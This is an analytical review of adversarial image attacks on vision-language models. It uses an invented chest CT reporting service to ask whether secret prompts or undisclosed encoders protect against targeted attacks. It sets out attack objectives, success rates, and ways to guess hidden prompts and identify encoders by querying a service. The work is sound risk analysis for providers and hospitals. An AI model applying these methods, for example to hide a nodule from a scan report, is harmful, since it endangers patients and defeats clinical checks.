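| Intended user | Radiologists, who approve each draft | Stated | Instructions for use |
| Form of output | A paragraph of draft text | Stated | Product page |
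| Whether the model takes a prompt | Probably yes | Inferred | The provider calls it a vision-language model |
| What the prompt asks for | Position, size and follow-up advice for each nodule | Inferred | Sample report |
| Preprocessing | A lung window | Inferred | Validation paper on an earlier version |
| Exact wording of the prompt | Nothing | Unknown | No document covers it |
| Rule for leaving out a doubtful nodule | Nothing | Unknown | No document covers it |
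| Base model and image encoder | "An open model adapted to CT" | Unknown | Validation paper, which gives no name |
| Version in use at the hospital | Product name only | Unknown | Procurement notice |

The five stated items make up the deployment domain, and the outsider learned them without sending the service any scans. Each of the three inferences could be wrong. The follow-up advice in the sample report might come from ordinary software that looks up a guideline after the model measures the nodule, in which case the prompt contains no request for it. The provider may have changed the window since the validation study. "Vision-language model" might describe a larger product family, while this service runs a fixed detector and pastes its results into a template.

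The encoder row should stay at "unknown" unless the outsider finds evidence about this particular service, for instance by querying it. CLIP is a common encoder, but its popularity doesn't show that this service uses it.

A provider can run the same exercise on its own product, starting from the true answers and checking whether any public document reveals more than intended. Sample reports and old papers are worth checking most closely, because the people who published them may not have thought of them as technical disclosures. A hospital can ask its supplier about the unknown items. A good first question is which base model the product uses, because the hospital may already run other products built on it.

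## How does the attacker turn the domain into plausible prompts?

The outsider knows the deployment domain of the invented chest CT service but not the wording of its prompt. The formula for a targeted attack includes the prompt, so the attacker needs some text to put in its place. Wang and colleagues use a language model to write that text, starting with the answer the attacker wants and working backwards to a question that could have produced it.

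### From a target answer to ten prompts

The attacker first chooses a target answer, yₜ, then gives it to GPT-4, which generates one instruction that yₜ would reasonably answer. For one target answer about food, GPT-4 generated "Can you describe what's in the picture you're looking at related to food?" The real prompt was "What are the essential components depicted in this image?" Both ask for a description of the picture, but only GPT-4's version mentions food, which it must have taken from the target answer.

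GPT-4 next rewords its guess nine times without changing the meaning, which makes a set of ten prompts, called Q, including the original. Wang and colleagues added this step because images made with a single guess often failed under the wider range of prompts that a real service might use. In the full attack, though, the size of the set made little difference, with a success rate on BLIP-2 of 50.4% for one prompt and 52.9% for 50.

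The attacker also needs an image of the target answer, because the surrogate model extracts features only from images. Stable Diffusion generates this target image, xₜ, from the text of the target answer, yₜ. Any mistake in the image carries over to the attack. In one failed case, the target answer described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion generated three giraffes and one man. The attacked model then mentioned giraffes and left out both people. A clean chest CT report may be even harder to turn into an image, since its main content is the absence of abnormalities, and the tests were not designed around such answers.

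Finally, the attacker alters the original image until its features resemble those of the target image across the set of prompts.

In this procedure, GPT-4 receives only the target answer, so it can infer the domain only from what that answer mentions. It could easily guess chest imaging from an answer that describes a 6 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. But an attacker who wants to hide a nodule might well choose an answer like "No abnormality", which could describe almost any scan, or even a non-medical photograph. The procedure also omits the intended user, the sample report and the other public details in the profile. An attacker could give GPT-4 those details too, but the tests do not measure how much they would help.

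### The objective

The surrogate model, M, consists of an image encoder and a connector, both taken from InstructBLIP. This connector reads the prompt as well as the image. M(x, q) therefore stands for the features that the surrogate extracts from image x when it receives prompt q. The first part of the objective compares the altered image x′ with the target image xₜ:

J_ins = average, over prompts q and r in Q, of ‖ M(x′, q) − M(xₜ, r) ‖²

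The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The attacker subtracts each number in one set of features from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences and adds them up. A result of zero would mean that the surrogate produces identical features for the two images. Ten prompts give 100 possible ordered pairs of q and r, and the attacker draws one pair at random at each of the 100 steps. Since q and r usually differ, the altered image has to match the target across differently worded prompts, which presumably discourages changes that work for only one phrasing.

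The second part has no prompt in it:

J_mf = f(x′) · g(yₜ)

Here f is an image encoder and g is a text encoder that its developers trained alongside f, so that a picture and a text that describes it have similar features. The dot means that the attacker multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results. A larger total means that the altered image is a better match for the target answer. Wang and colleagues combine the two parts:

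minimise J_ins − J_mf while no pixel changes by more than ε

The objective subtracts J_mf because the attacker wants a small distance from the target image and a close match to the target text. As before, ε is the perturbation budget.

Neither part includes a language model. The attacker can calculate how closely the features match, but cannot check in advance whether the hidden language model will turn them into yₜ. The guessed prompts affect only the surrogate's connector. If the real service's connector ignores the prompt, the guesses still influence which features the attacker focuses on, but they don't correspond to any step the service performs before its language model.

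An attacker who will accept any wrong answer may not need to guess the prompt. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attacked models that outline objects in an image in response to a prompt. The image encoder in these models works without the prompt, so the attack needed no prompt either. It pushed the features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original. A budget of 1/255 was often enough to change the outlines drastically, whether the prompt was a point, a box or text. The attack was untargeted, so it does not show how to get a chosen answer without guessing the prompt.

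### How close are the guesses?

Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 guessed prompts with the real ones, using CLIP text encoders to score similarity in meaning. Identical texts score 1. The guesses averaged 0.829 against the real prompts and 0.943 against paraphrases of the guesses. The researchers take these scores as a sign that the guessed prompts are high quality.

The figure of 0.829 is hard to interpret because there is no score for two unrelated prompts to compare it with. All the test prompts are requests about a picture, and most contain a word such as "image" or "picture", so even a poor guess might score well. The closest thing to a baseline is that when Wang and colleagues gave the six models unaltered images, the models' answers scored between 0.30 and 0.37 on average against the unrelated target answers. But descriptions of different scenes have less in common than two requests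 to describe a scene. A useful baseline would be the average score between pairs of the 11 real prompts. If that were also around 0.83, GPT-4's guess would be no better than picking one of the 11 at random.

The paraphrases added variety but were no closer to the real prompts than the original guesses, with an average of 0.828. If GPT-4 is wrong about what the service asks for, all ten prompts probably share the mistake.

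The test may also have made guessing easier than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues created the target answers by giving photographs and the real prompts to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The length and style of each answer may therefore have held clues to the prompt that GPT-4 later tried to recover. A real attacker would have to write the target answer without seeing the prompt.

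In a medical service, small differences in wording can matter even when the similarity score is high. A prompt that asks for nodules of 4 mm or more and one that asks for nodules of 6 mm or more would probably score close to 1, but the correct report on a 5 mm nodule differs between them. The score measures how similar two texts are, and a provider cannot convert it into the probability that the attack will work.

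### Attacks that do not guess the wording

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, introduced the idea of cross-prompt transfer and an attack called CroPA to improve it. They start with a set of ordinary prompts, ten by default, and make each one harder to attack while they work on the image. They do this by changing the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leave its words alone. A language model converts every token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. CroPA adds a small change, τ, to the prompt's embeddings and another, δ, to the image:

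minimise over δ, maximise over τ: Loss( F(x + δ, p + τ), yₜ )

The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target answer yₜ. At each step, the attacker picks one of the ten prompts and adjusts the image to lower the loss. Every few steps, the attacker also adjusts that prompt's embeddings to raise the loss, so the image has to work even as the prompts change to make the target answer less likely. At the end, the attacker discards τ and keeps only the altered image, which must stay within the budget (16/255 in these tests).

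The attack's success depends on the size of the prompt changes. In one variant, Luo and colleagues tried five step sizes for τ. The largest, 0.01, kept the optimisation from converging. The next largest, 0.001, gave the highest success rate, although other sizes reached a lower loss on the ten prompts used in the optimisation. Optimising the image against harder prompts made it fit those ten less closely but work better on new ones.

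Luo and colleagues attribute CroPA's advantage over using more prompts to its wider coverage of the embedding space. In a two-dimensional plot, the altered embeddings barely overlap with the originals and spread over a larger area than two sets of ordinary prompts combined. But when they converted each altered embedding back to the nearest word, they got the original word every time. They conclude that CroPA reaches points that no readable text can represent. A hidden prompt is readable text, so the service will never use those points. CroPA seems to work by making the image more robust, and it doesn't help the attacker work out what the prompt says.

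Adding ordinary prompts made more difference here than in the InstructTA tests. Luo and colleagues found that going from one prompt to five helped considerably, but going beyond ten added little.

An attacker can't run CroPA on a hosted service because it needs gradients through the whole model, including the language model. The attacker could run it on a surrogate, but Luo and colleagues found that the images transferred poorly to other models. CroPA is also slow: when Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reproduced its main claims in *Revisiting CroPA*, producing 50 images took more than six hours on a 48 GB graphics card. They then improved the attack by generating a picture of the target answer and starting from an image whose encoder features resembled that picture's, much as InstructTA does with its target image.

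In later work, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* that when a model is given an altered photograph of a cat, its internal predictions often still favour words about cats, which makes the attack fail under new prompts. Their method alters the image so that the model also predicts the target word at the image positions and a false caption, such as one that says the image shows a dog, straight after the image. With their settings, the image positions make up 36% of the objective, the caption 24% and the final answer 40%. This attack also needs the model's gradients. *GhostPrompt* (2026), a study of single prompts that mislead models across many images, cites these two methods as the examples of cross-prompt transfer.

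### Domain knowledge as a probability distribution

An attacker who knows the domain has a rough idea of which prompts are likely, and a probability distribution can express that idea. Let D be the domain and P(p | D) the probability, in the attacker's view, that a service in this domain uses prompt p. Let s(x′, p) be the chance that the altered image x′ produces the target answer under that prompt. The expected success of the image is then:

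E(x′) = sum, over all prompts p, of P(p | D) × s(x′, p)

InstructTA can be read as a rough version of this calculation. It gives each of its ten prompts a probability of 1/10 and every other prompt zero, and it uses the match between features in place of s, which the attacker can't measure. CroPA prepares the image for the most difficult versions of its prompts, which is closer to using a worst case than an average.

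*Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) uses an explicit distribution of prompts to protect pictures from misuse by image generators. The method starts with a rough text description of the picture and treats prompts as less likely the further they are from the picture in meaning. It then samples prompts from this distribution and alters the picture to cause the most disruption on average across them.

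This example uses the invented chest CT service, and its numbers are also invented. The attacker has prepared two altered scans. The attacker guessed prompts that ask for a list of nodules for scan A, and a broad mixture of prompts for scan B.

| What the hidden prompt asks for | Probability given the domain (invented) | Success of scan A (invented) | Success of scan B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
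| A list of nodules with size and position | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| A description of every abnormality | 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
| A comparison with an earlier scan | 0.15 | 20% | 40% |
| A completed form with fixed fields | 0.10 | 10% | 30% |
| Expected success | | 44% | 39% |

The expected success of scan A is 0.50 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.10 × 10% = 44%. An attacker who did not know the domain and considered all four kinds of prompt equally likely would expect 32.5% from scan A and 37.5% from scan B, and would submit scan B. Knowing the domain raises the expected success from 39% to 44% only because the attacker chooses scan A instead.

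The 44% is an average over the services the attacker might face, but a real service has its own prompt. Scan A succeeds 60% of the time if that prompt is of the first kind and 10% of the time if it is of the last. A provider knows its prompt, so it should test with that prompt rather than rely on an average over guesses.

### What a clinical prompt may contain

The 11 real prompts in the InstructTA tests are each at most 12 words long, and none includes case information, a required format or a rule about what to leave out. Luo and colleagues used a wider range of prompts, including yes-or-no questions about single objects and requests to count things or give a one-word label. These prompts are closer to a radiologist's question about one part of a scan, but they are still short and concern everyday photographs.

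Prompts that radiology researchers have published are quite different. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) has the model act as an expert radiologist and write the findings section of a chest X-ray report. If the patient has earlier studies, the model has to compare the new images with them and note any changes; otherwise, it has to organise the findings by anatomical region. Both versions of the prompt include an instruction to consider the clinical context.

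The templates in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), for example, have slots for the reason for the examination, the patient's history, the imaging technique and any comparison. They add material from a prior study only when a valid one is available.

Other prompts contain rules that decide what appears in the report. The template in *Eyes on the Image* (2025) gives the language model a list of conditions with probabilities predicted by another AI model. It tells the language model not to report anything below 50% and to be decisive above 70%. To remove a finding from the report, an attacker would probably have to push the other model's prediction below 50%. An attacker who guessed a prompt without this rule would miss that.

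Prompts in clinical use can also be long. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which includes a pilot study, prints one for writing a report's conclusion. The prompt sets out a role, a task, goals and a format, and includes instructions to answer the clinical question and not to repeat measurements. The system processes report text, not scans, so the example illustrates the style of clinical prompts more than the content of imaging prompts.

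These are research prompts, and commercial ones may differ, but they suggest that a hidden clinical prompt often combines a template with case information. The template stays much the same from patient to patient, and someone who knows the domain could probably guess its main request. Knowing the domain reveals little of the case information, which changes with every scan. A hospital employee who can open the patient's record might know most of that information without having seen the template. InstructTA's ten paraphrases imitate only a short version of the template, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether an image made that way still works when the real prompt also includes a page of history and an earlier report.

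## How much protection does a secret prompt give?

A secret prompt probably makes a targeted attack harder, but it does not stop one. On the open model BLIP-2, attacks that used no prompt produced the attacker's chosen answer about 40% of the time. It is unclear how much harder secrecy makes the attack, because Wang and colleagues never repeated their attack with the real prompt.

### InstructTA against attacks that use no prompt

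The main test used 1,000 everyday photographs, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and GPT-4 to judge success. For each photograph, Wang and colleagues picked a target answer and the real prompt that went with it, then gave BLIP-2 that prompt with the altered image. They compared InstructTA with two simpler attacks that also had a copy of BLIP-2's image encoder. MF-it uses only J_mf, the text-matching part of InstructTA's objective. MF-ii matches the altered image's features to those of a generated picture of the target answer.

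On 1,000 images, MF-it succeeded 401 times, MF-ii 414 times and InstructTA 519 times. Unaltered photographs matched the target answer once. With this many images, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about three percentage points either way, so InstructTA's 10.5-point lead over MF-ii is very unlikely to be luck.

The guessed prompts can't be credited with all of InstructTA's lead, because InstructTA also combines image matching with text matching and passes the image through a connector, which neither of the simpler attacks does.

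### What the ablations add

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a method and measure how much the results drop. Wang and colleagues ran several ablations on BLIP-2. The table groups them by whether the attack included text matching (J_mf) and by how many guessed prompts it used.

| | No guessed prompt | One guessed prompt | Ten guessed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without text matching | Not tested | 32.4% | 47.2% |
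| With text matching | 40.1% (MF-it) | 50.4% | 51.9% |

Paraphrasing the guessed prompt adds little to the full attack, which uses text matching. Going from one prompt to ten raised its success by 1.5 points, or 15 images in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Without text matching, the attack is weaker, and the same step raised success by 14.8 points.

The 32.4% is also lower than the 41.4% for MF-ii, which imitates the same kind of target picture without any prompt, so an attacker relying only on one guessed prompt would have done better with MF-ii. This is probably because the connector extracts features that suit the guessed prompt, which makes the image less effective when the real prompt differs.

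Adding the prompt-based part of the objective to text matching raised success from 40.1% to 50.4% with only one guessed prompt. This is the best evidence that guessing the prompt helps, but that part also uses the target picture and the connector, so an empty prompt might have produced the same gain.

### The shuffled prompts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the images still worked when the prompt changed. They shuffled the pairs of prompts and target answers, so BLIP-2 usually received a different prompt from the one that had produced the target answer. InstructTA succeeded 561 times and the two prompt-free attacks 419 times each.

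InstructTA's success rose by 42 with shuffling, though it should have fallen if a close guess were important. A separate measure of the answers' similarity to the targets fell slightly, from 0.588 to 0.582. Neither change suggests that the guess had to fit the particular prompt.

This is weak evidence about hidden prompts in general, because all 11 prompts are for much the same task. For example, "What does this picture represent?" and "Provide a description of the image below" differ mainly in wording. The judge also compared only content, so a prompt that changed only the form of the answer would not have counted against the attack.

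### The missing controls

Two differences would show what a provider gains from secrecy and what an attacker gains from knowing the deployment domain:

value of secrecy = success with the real prompt − success with guessed prompts

value of domain knowledge = success with guessed prompts − success with prompts from the wrong domain

Wang and colleagues measured the attack's success only with guessed prompts, where it was 51.9%. Knowing the real prompt should not make the attack worse, so success with it would presumably be between 51.9% and 100%. On BLIP-2, secrecy could therefore have reduced the success rate by anywhere from 0 to 48 percentage points.

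In the equally informative wrong-domain test, the attacker would build the image with prompts about road traffic when the target answer is about food. If the success rate stayed near 52%, the guessed prompts would be helping only by adding variety, and an attacker would not need to know what the service is for. A sharp fall would mean that domain knowledge matters. A third version with an empty prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the connector. A provider has the real prompt, so it can run all of these tests on its own model.

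### How many prompts the attacker needs

In CroPA, Luo and colleagues tested prompt changes across a wider range of tasks, but their attacker was much stronger, with full access to the model and twice InstructTA's budget. An attempt succeeded only if the model's answer exactly matched the target text, usually the single word "unknown".

The table gives the average success across four kinds of prompt. "Ordinary" means the attacker used the prompts as written, without CroPA's changes. OpenFlamingo is an open version of the Flamingo model.

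| Prompts used to make the image | OpenFlamingo, ordinary | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, ordinary | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

An attack image made with one ordinary prompt failed under most other prompts, even though the attacker had the whole model. A secret prompt therefore gives real protection against an attacker who uses only one prompt. Most of that protection disappears once the attacker uses five or ten prompts, which take almost no effort to write. Beyond ten, adding ordinary prompts brought no further gain, and CroPA improved by only three to six points.

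The kind of prompt affected CroPA's success much more on OpenFlamingo than on BLIP-2. With ten prompts, the attack's success rate on OpenFlamingo was 98% for questions about the particular image, 92% for general questions, 70% for one-word labels and 34% for captions. On BLIP-2 it was between 82% and 90% for all four. When Luo and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255 on OpenFlamingo, the average success rate fell from 74% to 45%, and the rate for captions fell to 3%.

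The low figures for captioning, the task closest to drafting a radiology report, may understate the risk to a report-drafting service. "Unknown" is an odd answer to force from a model asked for a caption, and the exact-match rule counts every near miss as a failure. Results also varied considerably with the target text. On OpenFlamingo, CroPA averaged 45% for "I cannot answer" and 87% for "metaphor", and Luo and colleagues could not explain such differences by the length or meaning of the text. None of the targets was a plausible false description of the image, which is what an attacker would want from a report-drafting service.

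### What the reproduction confirmed

Mittal and colleagues reran the CroPA experiments in 2025 and marked four claims as reproduced. CroPA worked across different target texts, beat ordinary prompts regardless of how many were used, improved with more optimisation steps and still performed better when the model also received two example images. With "unknown" as the target, its average success rate on OpenFlamingo was 77%, compared with 74% in the original. They used the original code, so they confirmed that the results can be repeated but did not test an independent implementation.

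The overall success rate rose with the number of steps, but success on individual tasks went up and down. For captions with the target "not sure", success was 0.1%, compared with 17% in the original.

The test with example images is the most relevant to clinical prompts, which may include earlier scans. The attacker made each image without the examples, and the model then received two extra images before answering. In the original study, this lowered the attack's success rate on captions from 34% to 26%. In the reproduction, the rate fell from 42% to 3%, while success on questions about the particular image stayed at 99%. Extra context can apparently disrupt an attack on free-text descriptions, but a provider cannot count on this because the drop varied so much between two runs of the same code.

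Mittal and colleagues also reported that their improved starting point for CroPA raised success on captions from 42% to 93% on BLIP-2 when the target text was "unknown". However, their BLIP-2 baselines for two of the five target texts match their OpenFlamingo results to four decimal places, so they may have copied the wrong numbers. Luo and colleagues had measured 84% for plain CroPA on captions with BLIP-2. If that is the right baseline, the gain is about 9 points rather than 51.

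### Why an attack on image features can survive a change of wording

When only the language model receives the prompt, the service's answer is:

y = G( C( f(x) ), p )

Here f is the image encoder, C the connector, G the language model and p the prompt. Suppose that an attacker alters image x to get x′, and that the encoder produces exactly the same features for x′ as for a target picture xₜ. Then f(x′) = f(xₜ), and for every possible p:

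G( C( f(x′) ), p ) = G( C( f(xₜ) ), p )

The service responds as if it had received the target picture, whatever the prompt asks. If the target picture were a clear chest CT, the model would answer as it does for a clear scan, whether the prompt asked for a list of nodules or for every abnormality. This holds even if the connector reads the prompt, because the connector receives the same features as it would from the target picture.

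Real attacks achieve only an approximate match, and the prompt affects how much the remaining difference matters. A request for a general description may get the same answer as it would with an exact match, while a question about one small region may depend on a detail that the attacker failed to change. Matching the features after a connector that reads the prompt, as the first part of InstructTA does, gives a weaker guarantee, because a match under the guessed prompt q does not ensure a match under the real prompt p. That would explain why paraphrases help when InstructTA relies on this part alone but add little once the encoder-level text match is present.

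Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, tested how far an attack on the encoder can go without any prompt. Their attack is untargeted and uses only the target's image encoder. It pushes the features of each image patch away from the originals and towards a "prototype". To make the prototypes, they sorted the features of 3,000 other photographs into 20 groups and averaged each group, and the attack uses the average least similar to the image. In simplified form, the objective is:

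maximise the sum, over patches j, of wⱼ × [ cos(v′ⱼ, pⱼ) − cos(v′ⱼ, vⱼ) ]

Here vⱼ is the original features of patch j, v′ⱼ is the altered ones, and pⱼ is the prototype's. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The weight wⱼ is larger for patches that the encoder relies on more. Mei and colleagues added the prototype because attacks that only push features away from the original tend to concentrate their changes on a few patches. In one of their examples, two other attacks changed parts of the model's description of a street scene but left the walking man in it, so the model still correctly answered that someone was crossing the street.

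With a budget of 2/255, the attack cut the caption score of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on a standard set of photographs from 115.5 to 6.1, a drop of 95%. Accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 74.5% to 33.9%, a relative drop of 54%. Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from questions a model can answer by guessing, such as yes-or-no questions. These are reductions in benchmark scores, so they can't be compared with InstructTA's success rates. On two newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, the average reduction was only 38% with a larger budget of 8/255.

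These results mean that keeping the prompt secret gives a service little protection against an attacker who has the encoder and will accept any wrong answer. Getting a particular wrong answer is harder, and the prompt may still have some effect in that case.

### When the prompt could still matter

An image can also be altered to change a model's answers to some prompts and not others. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, did this to protect privacy. They altered photographs so that a model would answer "Unknown" to a question such as how old the woman in the picture is, but would still say whether there was a building. Most updates in their method, ProAda, push the answers to privacy questions towards "Unknown", and about one in ten keeps the answers to general questions close to the originals.

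ProAda was tested on 200 photographs with BLIP-2, with full access to the model and a budget of 16/255. The model answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of the privacy questions and gave almost the same answer as it had for the unaltered photographs to 92.4% of the general ones. ProAda had used a fifth of the privacy questions and a twentieth of the general ones to make the images, so the effect extended to new questions on the same topics.

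The comparison methods are more informative about secret prompts. When Bai and colleagues used ordinary optimisation to make images with privacy questions alone, the model answered "Unknown" to 84.0% of those questions, while 82.0% of its general answers stayed intact. The attack therefore carried over well to new questions on the same subject but poorly to questions on other subjects. CroPA, a stronger attack, spread further beyond its subject and left only 55.3% of the general answers intact.

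The topic of a prompt seems to protect a service more than its exact wording does, but the provider advertises the topic. If attackers know that a service lists lung nodules, they can write prompts on that subject, and keeping the exact wording secret may add little protection. An attacker who knows only that a service reads chest CT scans might prepare for questions about nodules when the prompt asks about the aorta.

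However, this evidence conflicts, so any estimate of how far an attack spreads is uncertain. Luo and colleagues found that images made with ten ordinary prompts caused BLIP-2 to answer "unknown" to 68% of general questions. Bai and colleagues drew their general questions from the same list, yet even when they optimised images on both kinds of question, 77.8% of the general answers stayed intact. The studies used different photographs and mixes of prompts, which may explain the gap.

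The prompt can also supply information that competes with the image. Mei and colleagues found that their attack was less effective when a question triggered strong prior knowledge in the language model. For example, a model asked about the colour of a zebra may answer "black and white" whatever the altered image contains. In a chest CT service, a prompt that includes an earlier report of a 6 mm nodule might lead the model to mention the nodule even if the attacker has removed it from the new scan. But a model that relies on the earlier report could also miss a real change in the patient, so a provider should not treat this effect as a defence.

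Rules in the prompt are another obstacle for the attacker. Weakening the evidence for a nodule may be enough to remove it from the report if the prompt tells the model to leave out doubtful findings, but may fail if the model must mention every possible finding. A required form with a separate entry for each lung region could also expose a change that a short free-text summary would hide. None of these studies varied such rules, so their effect on success rates is unknown.

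Prompt-dependent images also make suspect scans harder to check. A hospital might run a suspect scan through another copy of the model and ask for a general description. If an attacker had designed the scan to make the model fail only when the prompt asks about nodules, the description could look normal. Bai and colleagues needed full access to the model to make such images, and the images rarely forced the chosen answer on a different model, so the threat is more realistic from an insider than from an outside customer. A hospital or provider investigating a suspect scan should still repeat the test with the prompt the service used.

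## Does the attacker also need to know the image encoder?

Knowing the image encoder helps an attacker, but some attacks have worked without it. Success rates range from near zero, when attacks are transferred between unlike models, to 78.5% against a proprietary model whose encoder the attackers did not know. The encoder may also not stay secret, because outsiders can sometimes find its name in documents or test for it by querying the service.

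### InstructTA's results by model

The table gives InstructTA's successes per 1,000 photographs on the six open models that Wang and colleagues attacked. The text-matching part of the attack used the right encoder for all six models, but the prompt-based part used it only for the first three.

| Model | Did the prompt-based part use the model's own encoder? | Text matching alone (MF-it) | InstructTA | Difference |
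|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 401 | 519 | 118 |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 233 | 300 | 67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | 121 | 164 | 43 |
| CogVLM | No | 71 | 103 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 18 | 41 | 23 |
| Otter | No | 17 | 37 | 20 |

InstructTA did better on every model that shares the surrogate's encoder than on any of the others, but the encoder mismatch can't explain the whole drop. Text matching alone had the right encoder for all six models, and its results follow the same order, so something else makes LLaVA-1.5 and Otter harder to attack. On those two models, adding the part of the attack that uses the mismatched encoder more than doubled the number of successes, which suggests some transfer between encoders.

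A matching encoder doesn't guarantee success either. MiniGPT-4 has the same encoder as BLIP-2 and much the same connector, but a different language model. InstructTA succeeded on it less than a third as often as on BLIP-2. GPT-4's judging may exaggerate this gap. It accepted far fewer of MiniGPT-4's answers as matches, although on a separate measure the attack increased their similarity to the target answer slightly more than it did for BLIP-2's answers (by 0.300 against 0.285).

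The query-only method, which needs no encoder, succeeded between 0 and 8 times per 1,000 across the six models, hardly more often than unaltered photographs. InstructTA has not been tested without the target's encoder. A provider could test this on its own service by running both parts of the attack with a different encoder, then comparing the results with those from the service's actual encoder.

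### Transfer between models

Luo and colleagues tested whether CroPA images made on one model also worked on another. The success rate was near zero between models with very different architectures. It was 8% from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP and 6% in the other direction, even though these two models normally share an encoder, but their language models were different. CroPA adjusts an image until one particular language model produces the target text, so much of that adjustment probably doesn't help with another.

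InstructTA focuses on image features and reached a 30% success rate on InstructBLIP with half of CroPA's perturbation budget. This rate is not directly comparable with CroPA's, because CroPA's exact-match rule for success is stricter.

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can build the image using several surrogate encoders at once. A change that misleads several encoders is more likely to mislead one that the attacker has never seen. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) used three open encoders and a perturbation budget of 8/255 to alter 1,000 photographs so that a model would name a chosen wrong object. They then tested the images on two proprietary general-purpose models. The attack succeeded 78.5% of the time on one and 13.5% on the other.

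Getting a model to name one wrong object is easier than getting it to produce a whole false description, so the 78.5% does not mean this attack is stronger than InstructTA. But keeping the encoder secret did not protect the first model. The second model resisted most of the images, and the tests do not show whether its encoder was the reason.

Knowing how the target resizes its input also helped. Hu and colleagues worked out both models' preprocessing by sending queries, then tuned the images to each model. This raised the success rate to 86.5% on the first model and 18.5% on the second.

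### Disclosure and reuse

Developers of open models often name the encoder. *InsightVision* (2025), a benchmark of how well models grasp implied meaning in pictures, lists the parts of several models it tested. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and LLaVA-OneVision both use SigLIP, and DeepSeek-VL uses two encoders. It lists no encoder for the proprietary GPT-4o. A closed medical service is usually more like GPT-4o, since FDA summaries rarely identify the encoder.

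If the image encoder isn't disclosed, an attacker can guess from those developers commonly use. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) explains that developers often reuse the same components because training encoders and language models from scratch is so expensive.

Many developers also leave the encoder unchanged. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes two common ways to train such a model, one that trains only the connector and one that trains both the connector and the language model. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a principal use of these encoders today is as a "frozen visual front-end". If a hosted service uses a frozen public encoder, an attacker can download an exact copy of it, even if the provider has changed the language model.

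Developers of medical AI can choose from encoders made for their field. Microsoft released BiomedCLIP, trained on figures and captions from biomedical articles, in 2023. In 2025, Google released MedSigLIP, a version of SigLIP trained further on medical images. An attacker might reasonably try such encoders first against a service that reads scans, but would still be guessing, because providers seldom publish whether they use one of these, a general encoder or their own.

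There are many general encoders. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks at least 153 pairings of encoders with language models. Some encoders appear more than once, but an attacker who picked one at random would usually be wrong. Choosing a popular encoder improves the odds, and an attacker who can query the service may be able to check the guess.

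### Testing for the encoder from outside

Some queries reveal how a model divides an image into patches. Hu and colleagues showed models grids of coloured squares and asked how many squares ran along each side. The models often miscounted when the squares' edges lined up with those of the encoder's patches, so that each patch held only one colour. The researchers inferred the patch size from the square sizes that caused these errors. With further tests, they also recovered the resolution to which one model resized its input.

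A basic version of this test costs about $10 to $50 in query fees. It narrows the list of possible encoders but doesn't identify which one the service uses, because many encoders use patches of 14 or 16 pixels. The attacker must also be able to ask about the grid. A chest CT service that attaches the same hidden prompt to every scan would report on nodules instead of counting squares.

Pre-trained Encoder Inference tries to identify the encoder itself. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, assume that the attacker has a list of candidate encoders and can query both the candidates and the service. The attacker also needs a few ordinary photographs. For each candidate, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until the candidate's features for the noise closely match its features for one of the photographs. If fᵢ is candidate i, x the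 photograph and x′ the generated image, the attacker wants to:

minimise ‖ fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) ‖²

The generated image still looks nothing like the photograph to a person, and other encoders normally produce quite different features for the two images. The attacker then submits the images to the service. If the service responds to the generated image as it does to the photograph, it probably uses candidate i.

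To compare candidates, the attacker averages the similarity of the service's responses over 50 pairs of images per candidate, which gives each candidate a score sᵢ. The next step is to work out how far each score stands above the others:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of all scores) / standard deviation of all scores

Fu and colleagues set a threshold of 1.7. The attacker names an encoder only if exactly one candidate exceeds it, and otherwise concludes that no candidate can be confirmed.

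The test first identified the right encoder for 16 of 18 image classifiers, which were built from six encoders and three sets of pictures, and gave no answer for the other two. It was then run on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model, with seven candidate encoders from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families. The right one, a version of CLIP that takes 336-pixel images, scored 0.73, with a z-score of 1.88. The other six scored between 0.57 and 0.66, with z-scores no higher than 0.62.

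Fu and colleagues estimate that about a million queries to a candidate encoder on a company's paid service would cost no more than $100, so querying seven candidates would cost up to $700. An attacker who runs an open encoder locally would not pay those fees.

The service under attack receives far fewer queries. In the LLaVA test, the attacker showed the model each generated image together with its photograph, in both orders, and asked how similar they were. This took 100 queries per candidate and 700 in total, so a loose query limit might not stop the attack.

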